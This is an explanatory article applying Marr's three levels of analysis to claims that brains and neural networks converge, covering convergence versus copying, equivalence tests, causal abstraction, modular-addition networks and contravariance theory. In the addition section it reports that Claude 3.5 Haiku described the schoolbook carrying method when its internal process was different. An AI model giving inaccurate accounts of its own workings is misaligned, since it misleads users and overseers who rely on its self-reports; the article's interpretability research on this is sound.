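# Marr's levels of analysis and claims that humans and AI have converged

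## What are Marr's levels, and what could humans and AI converge on?

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways of describing a system that processes information: what problem it solves and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. They are named after David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cognitive scientists have long used the levels to sort explanations of the mind, and researchers now also apply them to artificial intelligence (AI).

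Some artificial neural networks develop internal features that resemble features of brains, although nobody designed them to. Networks that process images often develop edge filters, units that respond to a boundary between light and dark at a particular place and orientation. Some networks that learn to navigate develop something like grid cells, which in animals are neurons that fire when the animal is at certain positions, which form a hexagonal lattice across the space it explores. Some writers infer from such findings that AI systems will also share human biases, motivations or even consciousness. Whether that follows depends on what brains and networks have in common, and what counts as the same differs between Marr's levels.

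### Three levels and a cash register

The scheme grew out of work on fly vision. Tomaso Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that he and Werner Reichardt had analysed the fly's visual system in terms of circuits, algorithms and behaviour. In long discussions in the spring of 1976, Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with a more abstract level, the computation the animal performs. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four levels: the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms the algorithm relies on, and the hardware.

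Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, illustrated the levels with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use a serial algorithm, and an engineer with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical one, but both perform the same computation. Marr had reduced the four levels to three by the time of his book *Vision*, published in 1982 after his death. Three became the standard number, though Poggio later wanted to add learning and evolution at the top.

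The computational level describes what function a system computes and why that function suits its situation. The main example in *Vision* is a supermarket cash register, which computes addition. Marr explained why it adds prices rather than, say, multiplying them by pointing to what shoppers take for granted. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and buying nothing along with something should cost the same as the something alone (the rules for zero). The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not affect the total (commutativity), and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately (associativity). Anyone who buys an item and returns it for a refund should end up having spent nothing (inverses). Marr held that these rules together define addition, which makes it the right function for the register to compute.

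The four rules do not quite determine addition. A register that cubed each price, added the cubes and took the cube root would satisfy all four and charge $1.26 for two one-dollar items. The theory needs at least one more rule, such as that two one-dollar items cost two dollars. Marr's method still works with this correction, but constraints that seem to allow only one answer sometimes allow others.

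*The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) observes that most commentators treat the computational level as a statement of only what function a system computes, whereas Marr also wanted to explain why it computes that function, which requires looking at the system's surroundings. The paper discusses a brainstem circuit that receives signals about how fast the eyes are moving and produces signals about where the eyes should be. The circuit performs integration, accumulating velocity over time. Integration suits the task because the position of a real eye changes by exactly that accumulated amount. The reason a system computes a function matters a good deal when comparing humans and AI, since two systems can compute the same function for quite different reasons.

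The algorithmic level covers the representations a system uses and the steps by which it turns inputs into outputs. In a brain or a network, a representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information the system uses. In a cash register, it is a notation for numbers. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each notation makes some facts easier to see and others harder. Powers of ten are obvious in Arabic numerals, and powers of two are obvious in binary. The notation also affects which procedures are practical. With Arabic numerals, one can add the rightmost digits first and carry, but Roman numerals make addition awkward and multiplication more so.

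The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the algorithm, such as neurons or chips. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm that the cash register's wires and transistors carry out. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

Each level constrains the others but doesn't fully determine them. For example, nerve fibres can grow individually and in three dimensions, so brains can have far more connections than conventional circuits and are better suited to parallel procedures. Marr thought the computational level was the most important of the three. In his view, neurons alone can no more explain perception than feathers alone can explain how birds fly, since the shape of a wing makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

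### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own, called its activity. Training sets the weights, which usually start out random. The network works through some examples and gets a score on its training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, such as prediction error or reward. An automatic procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and the process repeats many times. The adjustable numbers run into the billions, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Engineers choose the objective, the data and the layout of the network, but training determines the rest, so an edge filter inside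 a network counts as a finding.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next word or part of a word in a text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to them. It starts from the training objective at the computational level, looks for representations and procedures at the algorithmic level, and places units and weights at the implementation level. Strictly, the physical parts are the chips, since a unit is itself a number in a program.

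People understand the objective better than the other pieces because they wrote it, and it can explain some odd behaviour. When experimenters asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. This is probably because 30 appears more often than 29 in ordinary text, which matters for predicting the next word even though it is irrelevant to counting. There is no reason to expect the same pattern of mistakes from people, because they do not learn to count by predicting text.

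### Convergence, descent and copying

Convergence means that two systems arrive at the same feature without copying it or inheriting it from a common source. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where the textbook case is the camera eye, which both vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) have. The last common ancestor of the two groups had no image-forming eye (Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*), so each lineage evolved its own.

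Likeness can also come from common descent. The human arm and the bat wing have matching bones because both species inherited them from a shared ancestor. Convergence and common descent can both shape a single organ. More than 60% of the gene transcripts active in the octopus eye have counterparts in vertebrate eyes, according to earlier work cited by Gavriouchkina and colleagues, so these independently evolved eyes seem to be built partly from inherited genes. It is therefore safer to ask whether a particular feature converged than whether two whole systems did.

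Brains and artificial networks have no common ancestor, so the main alternative to convergence as an explanation for their similarities is copying. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and it may be humanlike because it reproduces patterns in that text. Ku and colleagues describe models whose similarity judgments reproduce the human colour wheel and the helix along which people arrange musical pitch, although the models had no direct experience of colour or sound. Such a likeness may be real, but it does not indicate that model and brain arrived at the same solution independently.

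Researchers do not always distinguish convergence from copying. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) uses the phrase "convergent evolution" for the finding that AI models resemble human brain activity more closely as they get better at their tasks. It applies the phrase to both language and vision models, although copying could account for some of the resemblance in language models.

At the computational level, humans and AI could come to compute the same function for the same reason. At the algorithmic level, they could share a representation, a procedure, or both. They have much less room to converge at the implementation level, because brains consist of living cells and AI runs on silicon. Findings of edge filters and grid cells concern tuning, which is how one unit's activity depends on a stimulus or a position. They are therefore evidence primarily about representations, and concluding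 more from them requires a test of sameness for the other levels too.

People also disagree about how far convergence goes. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong position, which it calls Universality, that all sufficiently capable systems end up with the same representations because there is one best way of representing the world. The paper defends a weaker position, that systems share representations where their constraints (such as senses, data and objectives) overlap and differ where the constraints differ. A network that learns to recognise dog breeds detects different image features from one that learns to detect tumours, and neither has a worse model of the world.

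Marr expected much the same of animals. The housefly's visual system detects whether a surface is looming fast enough for the fly to land on it and whether a small patch is moving against its background, but it probably contains no representation of surfaces as such. Human vision produces descriptions of shape and spatial arrangement. Flies and humans both have vision, but they use it to solve different problems.

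### From shared features to shared psychology

Written out, the inference from convergence to a humanlike AI goes roughly as follows:

1. Brains and artificial networks have independently developed some of the same features.
2. They did so because similar problems and pressures lead to similar solutions.
3. Human psychology, including its biases and motivations, is part of the solution that brains arrived at.
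4. Therefore AI systems will share human psychology.

In *Time to take AI consciousness seriously*, Samuel Hammond (2026) argues that because brains and neural networks learn similar representations, we should expect AI systems under similar pressures to converge on "something functionally analogous to whatever consciousness does for us". He presents this as a reason to take AI consciousness seriously but doesn't claim it as proof. He also relies on the fact that language models train on human text, but that argument is about copying rather than convergence and needs separate evidence.

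The weak point is the step to the conclusion. Even if brains and networks have converged on edge filters, and the problem of seeing explains why, that leaves open whether the same problem explains any given human bias or motive. The eyes of humans and octopuses show how such reasoning can fail. The human retina faces backwards, so its nerve fibres have to leave through a hole in it, which is the blind spot that *Educating the blind brain* describes. An octopus's nerve fibres leave from behind the retina, so the octopus has no blind spot. The two eyes are strikingly alike, but it would be wrong to infer from this that the octopus has a blind spot too, because the blind spot comes from the wiring, which is one of the things that did not converge.

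Convergence gives reason to expect a human trait in an AI only if the AI shares whatever explains the trait in humans, at the level where the explanation lies. We can call this general rule the transfer condition, where "transfer" means applying a finding about human psychology to an AI system. It builds on Marr's remark that, because the levels are only loosely related, a correct explanation of an observation about perception has to be at the appropriate level.

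Two of Marr's examples are at the level of physical mechanism: the afterimage that lingers after someone stares at a light bulb, and people's ability to match any colour with a mixture of three primaries, which is mainly due to the three types of cone in the human eye. Even if an AI system recognised objects exactly as well as a person does, that would be no reason to expect it to have either trait. Networks that work on digital photographs do usually receive three colour channels, but that is because engineers designed cameras and screens around human eyes, so this similarity also comes from copying.

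The transfer condition is necessary but not sufficient, so an AI that meets it may still lack the trait. The condition also applies only to convergence, and a language model could instead pick up a human habit from text without sharing any of the habit's causes in humans. Applying the condition to a bias or a motivation requires first finding out which of Marr's levels explain it, and there may be more than one.

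The Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations as one looks at it, is a small example of this. Marr thought part of the explanation must be a neural circuit with two stable states, but few people would accept an account that didn't mention that the flat drawing has two equally plausible three-dimensional interpretations. Any system that tries to recover depth from the drawing alone faces that ambiguity, so there is some reason to expect a network that does so to be open to both interpretations. The flipping, however, depends on the circuit, so a network without that kind of circuit might settle on one interpretation and stay there.

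## When do two systems count as the same at each level?

Applying the transfer condition requires a way to tell when two systems are the same at a given level. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak from strong equivalence in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. A pocket calculator and a careful schoolchild are weakly equivalent at adding two-digit numbers, whether or not they use the same procedure.

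### A criterion for each level

Two systems count as the same at the computational level if they are weakly equivalent, meaning that they compute the same function over the inputs that matter, and if that function suits their situations for the same reason. Systems can meet one condition without the other. A bank's computer that keeps a running total of deposits does much the same thing as the brainstem circuit that accumulates eye velocity, but for unrelated reasons. The two will therefore share only the properties that follow from the arithmetic, and not those that depend on having eyes. Weak equivalence is hard to establish because any test covers only some of the inputs, so two systems that agree on every sum up to 100 may still disagree at 1,000.

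Two systems are the same at the algorithmic level if they use the same representations and apply the same steps to them, which is called strong equivalence. Two systems can meet only one of these conditions. For example, a brain and a network that both have edge filters share a representation, but they may then do quite different things with it.

Behaviour gives some evidence about procedures. Pylyshyn suggested looking at how the time a task takes varies with the input. Someone who adds in columns should slow down as the numbers get longer, and a system that doesn't slow down is probably doing something else. Mistakes are also evidence. Ku and colleagues describe models that take both images and text. These models easily find an object with a distinctive feature, but get worse at finding one with a particular combination of features as the number of other objects grows. People show the same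 pattern. The models also mix features up, much as a person who glimpses a red square and a blue circle may remember a red circle. This is probably because people and models both process several objects at once using shared representations of colour and shape, so the features interfere. That is a similarity at the algorithmic level, though many different procedures could have this property.

Two systems are the same at the implementation level if they have the same kinds of physical parts, arranged in the same way and performing the same functions. Two calculators of the same model meet this standard, but a brain and a computer chip don't. Researchers who count a network's units and weights as its implementation can apply a looser test, which compares the pattern of connections and ignores what the parts are made of.

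### Two ways to add 36 and 59

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses column addition as its example of an algorithmic-level description. To add 36 and 59, the procedure is to add the ones first (6 + 9 = 15), write 5 and carry 1. The next step is to add the tens and the carried 1 (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), which gives 95.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, also answers 95. Anthropic's researchers studied how in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a substitute for the network out of parts that are easier to interpret, traced which parts contributed to the answer, and checked their account by altering activity in the original model. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get roughly 92. The other deals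 only with the last digits and contains features that respond when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, so the answer ends in 5. Later parts of the network combine the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than five away from the true sum, and it doesn't need a carried 1. For this sum, the model and a child who adds in columns are weakly but not strongly equivalent, so we would expect them to make different mistakes. A child who forgets to carry will get 85, but can't make that mistake on 32 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. A system with a poor estimate could be off by ten in either direction on either sum.

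When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, its output described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This doesn't match what they found inside the network. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but had to work out its own way of adding. The model's explanation therefore resembles a child's because it was copied from people. A system's description of its own method is just another output, so it can't establish strong equivalence.

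### Testing for an algorithm by intervention

A more direct test is to change something inside the system and see what happens. Researchers have formalised this idea as causal abstraction. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a network runs an algorithm if the two would respond the same way to matching changes.

In column addition, for example, the algorithm has an internal variable, the carry, which is 1 for 36 + 59 and 0 for 32 + 54. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain pattern of activity in a network represents the carry. They run the network on 32 + 54 and record that activity, then run it on 36 + 59 and paste the recorded activity in. In the algorithm, changing the carry from 1 to 0 would change the answer from 95 to 85. If the network also answers 85, the swap has had the same effect as changing the carry. The researcher repeats this with many pairs of sums and with the algorithm's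 other variables.

Real networks rarely pass this test on every swap. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers usually look for approximate causal abstraction, scored by the proportion of swaps that have equivalent effects in the network and the algorithm. This is much better than comparing outputs, because a system that adds by another method may give the same outputs but have nothing inside it that behaves like a carry.

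However, the test needs a translation between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables, and its result depends heavily on how complicated that translation is allowed to be. The simplest option assigns each variable its own set of units. A more permissive one allows linear maps, which can pick out a direction in the combined activity of many units. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible translation is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves that task, under fairly mild conditions. The main condition is that each layer keeps all the information in the input.

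Their experiments went further than the theorem. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the one who isn't doing the giving. With a flexible enough translation, the researchers matched this algorithm perfectly to language models that had random weights and could not do the task. The match came from the translation, much as someone free to choose any codebook can decode any page as any message.

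Linear maps avoided this problem. They came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance. But requiring linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow. Their proof shows that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned one would work on new inputs.

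A different problem with strict translations is that several algorithms may pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Many combinations of simpler logical operations compute XOR. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The network was small enough to search exhaustively, with only two hidden layers of three units each.

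The researchers tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings onto the network, with at least one for each algorithm. They also started from the network and found 85 parts that could compute XOR on their own. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logical steps. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but did not eliminate the problem.

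These are toy networks, and large models may have fewer competing explanations, but Méloux and colleagues point out that somebody would need to show this. They also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it lets people predict and control a network. That seems right for many engineering purposes, but it doesn't help with convergence, where the claim is that a network uses the same algorithm as people rather than some other one. Anyone making such a claim should test rival algorithms as well, decide in advance how complex a translation to allow, and check that an untrained network fails.

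### Clocks, pizzas and the fineness of description

Even when we know two procedures perfectly, it may be unclear whether they are the same. The best-studied example is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with 59 numbers and reported that the networks learned two different algorithms.

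Both algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle. The clock algorithm then adds angles. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, and 30° is the position of 1.

The pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers. If the numbers are at angles A and B, this midpoint lies on a line through the centre at angle (A + B)/2, at a distance of |cos((A − B)/2)| from the centre. The line therefore depends only on the sum. For example, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both equal 1 on the clock. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, fairly near the centre, while the midpoint of 6 and 7 is at 195°, near the edge. Both lie on the same line, on opposite sides of the centre. To find the sum, the network only has to identify which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint.

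The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. If two numbers are directly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which belongs to every slice. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks compensate for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left one pizza network with a single circle, it was right only 32.8% of the time, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

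They used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart in two networks with different kinds of attention, the component of a language model that controls how information from different parts of the input is combined. In the network with attention fixed in advance, the strength of the correct answer depended heavily on how far apart the two numbers were, as expected from the pizza algorithm. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs from each of that network's circles, and the clock formula for about 75%. In the network with ordinary attention, which training can adjust, the distance mattered much less, so they concluded that it was using the clock algorithm.

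McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both kinds of network follow the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. Several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, but only 10 also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of units similarly favours a set of candidate answers, though less sharply, and adding up the groups' contributions singles out the right one. The number of groups a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock. On this view, clock and pizza differ like two programs that carry out the same search but store their lists differently.

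McCracken and colleagues suggest that their abstract algorithm belongs at Marr's computational level, but it fits better at the algorithmic level, as a coarse description, because it specifies how to reach the answer. A computational-level description would cover only the fact that the networks add numbers on a clock face, and why they do.

It is also disputed whether the clock and pizza networks use different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one clock and one pizza, and examined groups of units together instead of one at a time. In both networks, the activity feeding into the first layer after attention formed a flat disc, the shape that the pizza algorithm predicts. They concluded that the two networks use the same algorithm and that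 the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". A differently built network, which received the two numbers side by side, differed from both because it arranged the numbers on the surface of a doughnut.

Part of this dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because whether two systems count as the same depends on how finely they are described. All correct adders are the same if the description is coarse enough, and no two are the same if it is fine enough. How fine it needs to be depends on what one wants to infer from it. Someone who wants to predict trouble with opposite numbers needs to know whether the system takes midpoints, so "it narrows down the candidates" is too coarse, even if it is true. Likewise, under the transfer condition, a shared algorithm gives reason to expect a human trait in an AI only if the description that fits both is fine enough to include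 whatever produces the trait.

### Four things to separate in a trained system

The designer of Marr's cash register chooses a function and then a procedure for computing it. A trained network acquires both through training, so it helps to distinguish the training objective, the learning procedure that adjusts the weights, the function the trained network computes, and the procedure it uses to compute that function.

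In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) apply Marr's levels to DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, they say, its goal is to choose actions that maximise reward. At the algorithmic level, it uses Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow each possible action, then adjusts each estimate towards the reward received plus the best estimate of the reward still to come. The neural network that stores these estimates belongs to the implementation level.

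This is a sensible description of a program that learns. But training also leaves behind a trained player, which takes in the screen and outputs an estimate for each action. Q-learning explains how the player got its weights, but not what it does with the image. Two players trained by Q-learning might track a ball in different ways, and a player trained by another method might track it the same way as one of them.

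| | DQN | Claude 3.5 Haiku adding two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Reward in the game | Mainly predicting the next piece of text |
| Learning procedure | Q-learning | Repeated small changes to the weights that improve the predictions |
| Function computed | From the screen to an estimated future reward for each action | From two numbers to their sum, at least for the sums it gets right |
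| Procedure used | Whatever the layers do with the image | A rough estimate and a last digit, worked out in parallel |

Hamrick and Mohamed accept that other classifications are possible, and they apply the levels again to the part of DQN that processes images. That part's task is to produce a compact description of the scene that doesn't change when objects shift position. Its algorithm is convolution, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, and its implementation is the hardware.

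Critics have complained that DQN doesn't really know what a paddle or a ball is in the game Breakout. This could mean that the objective rewards points without requiring knowledge of objects, or that this kind of network is badly suited to representing them. If we separate the trained player from the learning program, a third possibility is that this particular player happens not to represent the paddle, which we could settle only by looking inside it.

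The objective and the function can also differ from what users have in mind. GPT-4's trouble with lists of 29 letters was one sign of this. Ku and colleagues describe another, in which the model decoded messages written in a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a probable sentence but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words, although the cipher works the same way for both. The function it computed was therefore decoding with a bias towards likely text. A learned goal can also differ from the training objective, which matters for claims about motivation.

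A claim that brains and networks have converged could be about any of the four. If both learn from rewards, they learn in a similar way, but they may still end up with different functions or procedures. Poggio's proposal to add learning and evolution to Marr's levels would at least give such similarities a level of their own.

### Criticisms of the scheme

At a Cambridge meeting on Marr's legacy, the neuroscientists Jonathan Pillow of Princeton and Máté Lengyel of Cambridge debated whether Marr's levels are worth keeping. They published their cases in 2024. Lengyel defended the levels as a useful framework for neuroscience. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, says he used to revere the scheme and now has three objections to it.

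Pillow first objects that Marr favoured the computational level and wanted researchers to start there. That approach worked for simple problems, such as locating a sound by the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. It failed for object recognition, where methods that learn from large collections of images overtook Marr's own approach. Grid cells were also a surprise, discovered by recording neurons rather than through theory. This objection is mainly to Marr's advice about the order of research, and two systems may have converged whichever level researchers studied first. But Pillow adds that for hard problems it is difficult to say what the computational problem is. If nobody can state precisely what function object recognition involves, it is hard to check whether a person and a network compute the same one.

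He also objects that the levels don't separate cleanly in brains. The same sorting program can run on many different computers, but in a brain the connections arguably are the computation. Ku and colleagues make a similar point about artificial networks, which they say blur the line between algorithm and implementation. If changing the connections changes the procedure, then a shared pattern of connections may be evidence of a shared algorithm, and a difference in connections can't be dismissed as a hardware detail. Some separation remains in artificial networks, because the same weights can run on different chips with almost identical results. It is therefore better to say whether two systems share connections, tuning or physical materials than to say they share an implementation.

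The third objection is that the list of levels is arbitrary. Pillow notes that one could place recurrent neural networks, whose units feed back into one another, at any of the three levels, and that other authors have proposed anything from two levels to seven. This does little damage to a convergence claim that states exactly what is shared. He et al. defend the scheme on roughly these grounds, as a way to make clear what kind of claim each study makes. "This model can complete sentences grammatically" is a different claim from "it finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and then chooses the verb", and both differ from "these units encode whether the subject is plural". Hamrick and Mohamed welcome disagreement about where something belongs, because arguing about it reveals people's assumptions.

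Love (2015) points out in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* that many computational-level theories assume people behave optimally given their goals and surroundings. When such a theory fails, its author can revise the assumed goal or surroundings until it fits. The same freedom makes it easy to say that a brain and a network solve the same problem, since a loose enough description will cover both. A convergence claim at this level should therefore describe the problem specifically enough that the description could turn out to be wrong about one of the two systems.

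Love prefers to start from the algorithmic level and test models of mental procedures against both behaviour and brain activity. In one study he describes, people learned to sort items using a rule that had exceptions. For each trial, a model of the learning process estimated how familiar the item seemed and how much the learner had to correct afterwards. Both estimates tracked activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory.

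This kind of work is slow. Love mentions that psychologists have argued for decades over whether people classify things by comparing them with remembered examples or with an average member of the category. Researchers can copy an artificial network, rerun it and alter any unit, but can't do that with a person. For many tasks, it may therefore be easier to find out which algorithm the network uses than which one people use, and a claim that the algorithms are the same requires knowing both.

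## Does a shared problem lead to a shared solution?

Many arguments for convergence start from the claim that a brain and a network face the same problem at the computational level, and infer that they have probably arrived at the same representations and steps for solving it. Addition is a counterexample, since Claude 3.5 Haiku and a schoolchild add 36 and 59 in different ways. But addition is easy, and defenders of the inference think that hard problems have fewer possible solutions.

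### The contravariance principle

The harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, and the more alike any two of those systems are likely to be. Cao and Yamins (2021) call this the contravariance principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. Very different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, perhaps just by measuring how much of the picture is dark. Sorting photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories is much harder, because the same object looks different from each angle and distance. A network that succeeds at this is therefore more likely to resemble the primate visual system, which can also do it.

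Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every solution to the harder task also solves the easier one. By this definition, making a task harder can never add solutions, which they accept is a tautology. It doesn't follow that the remaining solutions are more alike. Suppose any number from −1 to 1 solves an easy task, and a harder task requires a number whose square is exactly 1. The harder task has only two solutions, −1 and 1, but they are as far apart as any two solutions to the easy task can be. The claim that harder tasks make solutions more alike therefore needs either evidence or extra assumptions.

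The definition also ranks two tasks by difficulty only if every solution to one solves the other, so we can't use it to decide whether predicting text is harder than recognising objects.

Cao and Yamins offer the principle as a heuristic and describe several ways it can fail. A task may have had many workable solutions, and evolution may have happened to find one that later species inherited. All mammals could then share a feature that the task never required, and we would have no reason to expect it in a network. Brains also face limits on energy, materials and growth that networks don't, and these may have shaped a feature more than the task did.

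### Contravariance theory

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the principle into theorems about layered networks. Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result. The function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The theorems compare two networks by their weighted sums, before the nonlinear function is applied.

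Two layers are weakly aligned if an affine map turns the activity of one into the activity of the other without losing information. For every input in the task, each unit in network B equals a fixed weighted sum of the units in network A, plus a constant. In symbols, *z*<sub>B</sub> = *Tz*<sub>A</sub> + *a*, where *T* holds the weights and *a* the constants. Two layers are strongly aligned if their units pair off, with each unit equal to its partner apart from scale. Both terms describe internal activity, unlike Pylyshyn's weak equivalence, which concerns only inputs and outputs.

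For example, suppose a layer of network A has two units with sums *x* and *y*, and the corresponding layer of network B has two units with sums *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. The layers are weakly aligned, because anyone who knows one pair of sums can work out the other, but they are not strongly aligned, because neither unit in A matches a unit in B.

ReLU can then erase a difference between inputs in one network but not in the other. For example, one input might have *x* = −1 and *y* = −2, and another *x* = −3 and *y* = −1. Network A outputs two zeros for both, since all its sums are negative. Network B has sums of −3 and 1 for the first input, so it outputs 0 and 1, but for the second it has sums of −4 and −2 and outputs two zeros. Only network B still distinguishes the inputs. If its next layer uses that difference, the networks can't be weakly aligned there.

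Theorem 1 reverses this reasoning. If two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, the units in the earlier layer that the task uses must match one to one. A unit counts as used if its sum is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. (If a unit's sum is always positive, ReLU doesn't change it.) Each used unit produces a kink, a sudden change of slope where its sum crosses zero. An affine map that loses no information can't remove a kink, so the two networks must have kinks in the same places, which is possible only if these units match.

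The theorem gives a lower bound:

matched fraction of units ≥ *m*/*d*

Here *d* is the number of units in the layer, and *m* is the fewest units in that layer that any network of the same general design could use and still do the task to the required accuracy. In a layer of 100 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% match if the task requires 80 units, but only 10% if it requires 10, although more may match. In this theory, *m* also measures how hard the task is.

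Theorem 1 assumes that the two networks are already weakly aligned at two layers. It doesn't explain why networks that do the same task would become aligned. Yamins and Nayebi address this with a result they call zippering, after a pattern that earlier experiments had found in image classifiers trained from different random weights. The classifiers' activity was close to linearly aligned before each nonlinear step, less aligned after it, and more aligned again at the next layer.

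According to the zippering theorem, if two minimal networks are weakly aligned at a late layer, they are strongly aligned at the layers before it. A minimal network is roughly one with no redundant units, such as two units that do the same job or cancel each other out. The proof works backwards from the late layer, whose activity each network computes by adding up the outputs of the layer before. In minimal networks there is almost always only one way to build a given function like this, so both networks must use the same units one layer earlier. The same argument then applies to the layer before that. Exceptions make up a vanishingly small share of all possible weight settings.

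This would connect the computational level to the algorithmic level, since agreement at the output would force agreement inside. It is also more informative than an earlier result of Nayebi's about capable agents, which showed only that some reversible mapping connects two minimal systems. Sutter and colleagues found that a reversible mapping with no other restrictions can match a network to almost any algorithm, whereas affine maps are much more restrictive.

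### Do a brain and a language model meet the assumptions?

The theorems fit best when two copies of one network learn the same task, starting from different random weights. A brain and a language model differ from each other far more than two such copies do.

Zippering requires a layer at which the two systems already agree. A language model's final layer gives a score to every possible next piece of text. The brain has no obvious counterpart to that layer, because its final outputs are movements, including those of speech, and people use language to ask for things and make jokes as well as to anticipate words. Similar behaviour would not be enough, because two classifiers that give every photograph the same label may assign quite different scores to the other labels, and the theorem requires the scores to agree.

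Yamins and Nayebi distinguish their theory from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different tasks, such as recognising images and predicting text, still come to represent the world similarly because it is the same world. They say the support for that hypothesis is mostly empirical and the alignment it describes is much lower. A language model and a whole brain seem more like systems with different tasks than like two solutions to one task.

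Real systems also agree only approximately. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of zippering for approximate agreement, but the mismatch can grow with each layer back through the network, by a factor that varies between networks. If the factor were 2, a mismatch at the last layer could be about a thousand times larger ten layers earlier. They haven't calculated these factors for real networks, so it is hard to tell how close the agreement must be for the theorem to guarantee much.

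It is also unknown whether real networks and brains are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi leave testing this to future work, but they give reasons to think they might be. A model can have many more weights than it needs while still using most of the units in each layer, and language models have kept improving as they grow, which suggests that the added units do something useful. They also speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because spare neurons waste energy. But spare neurons can also be useful, since a brain without them would lose something whenever a neuron died.

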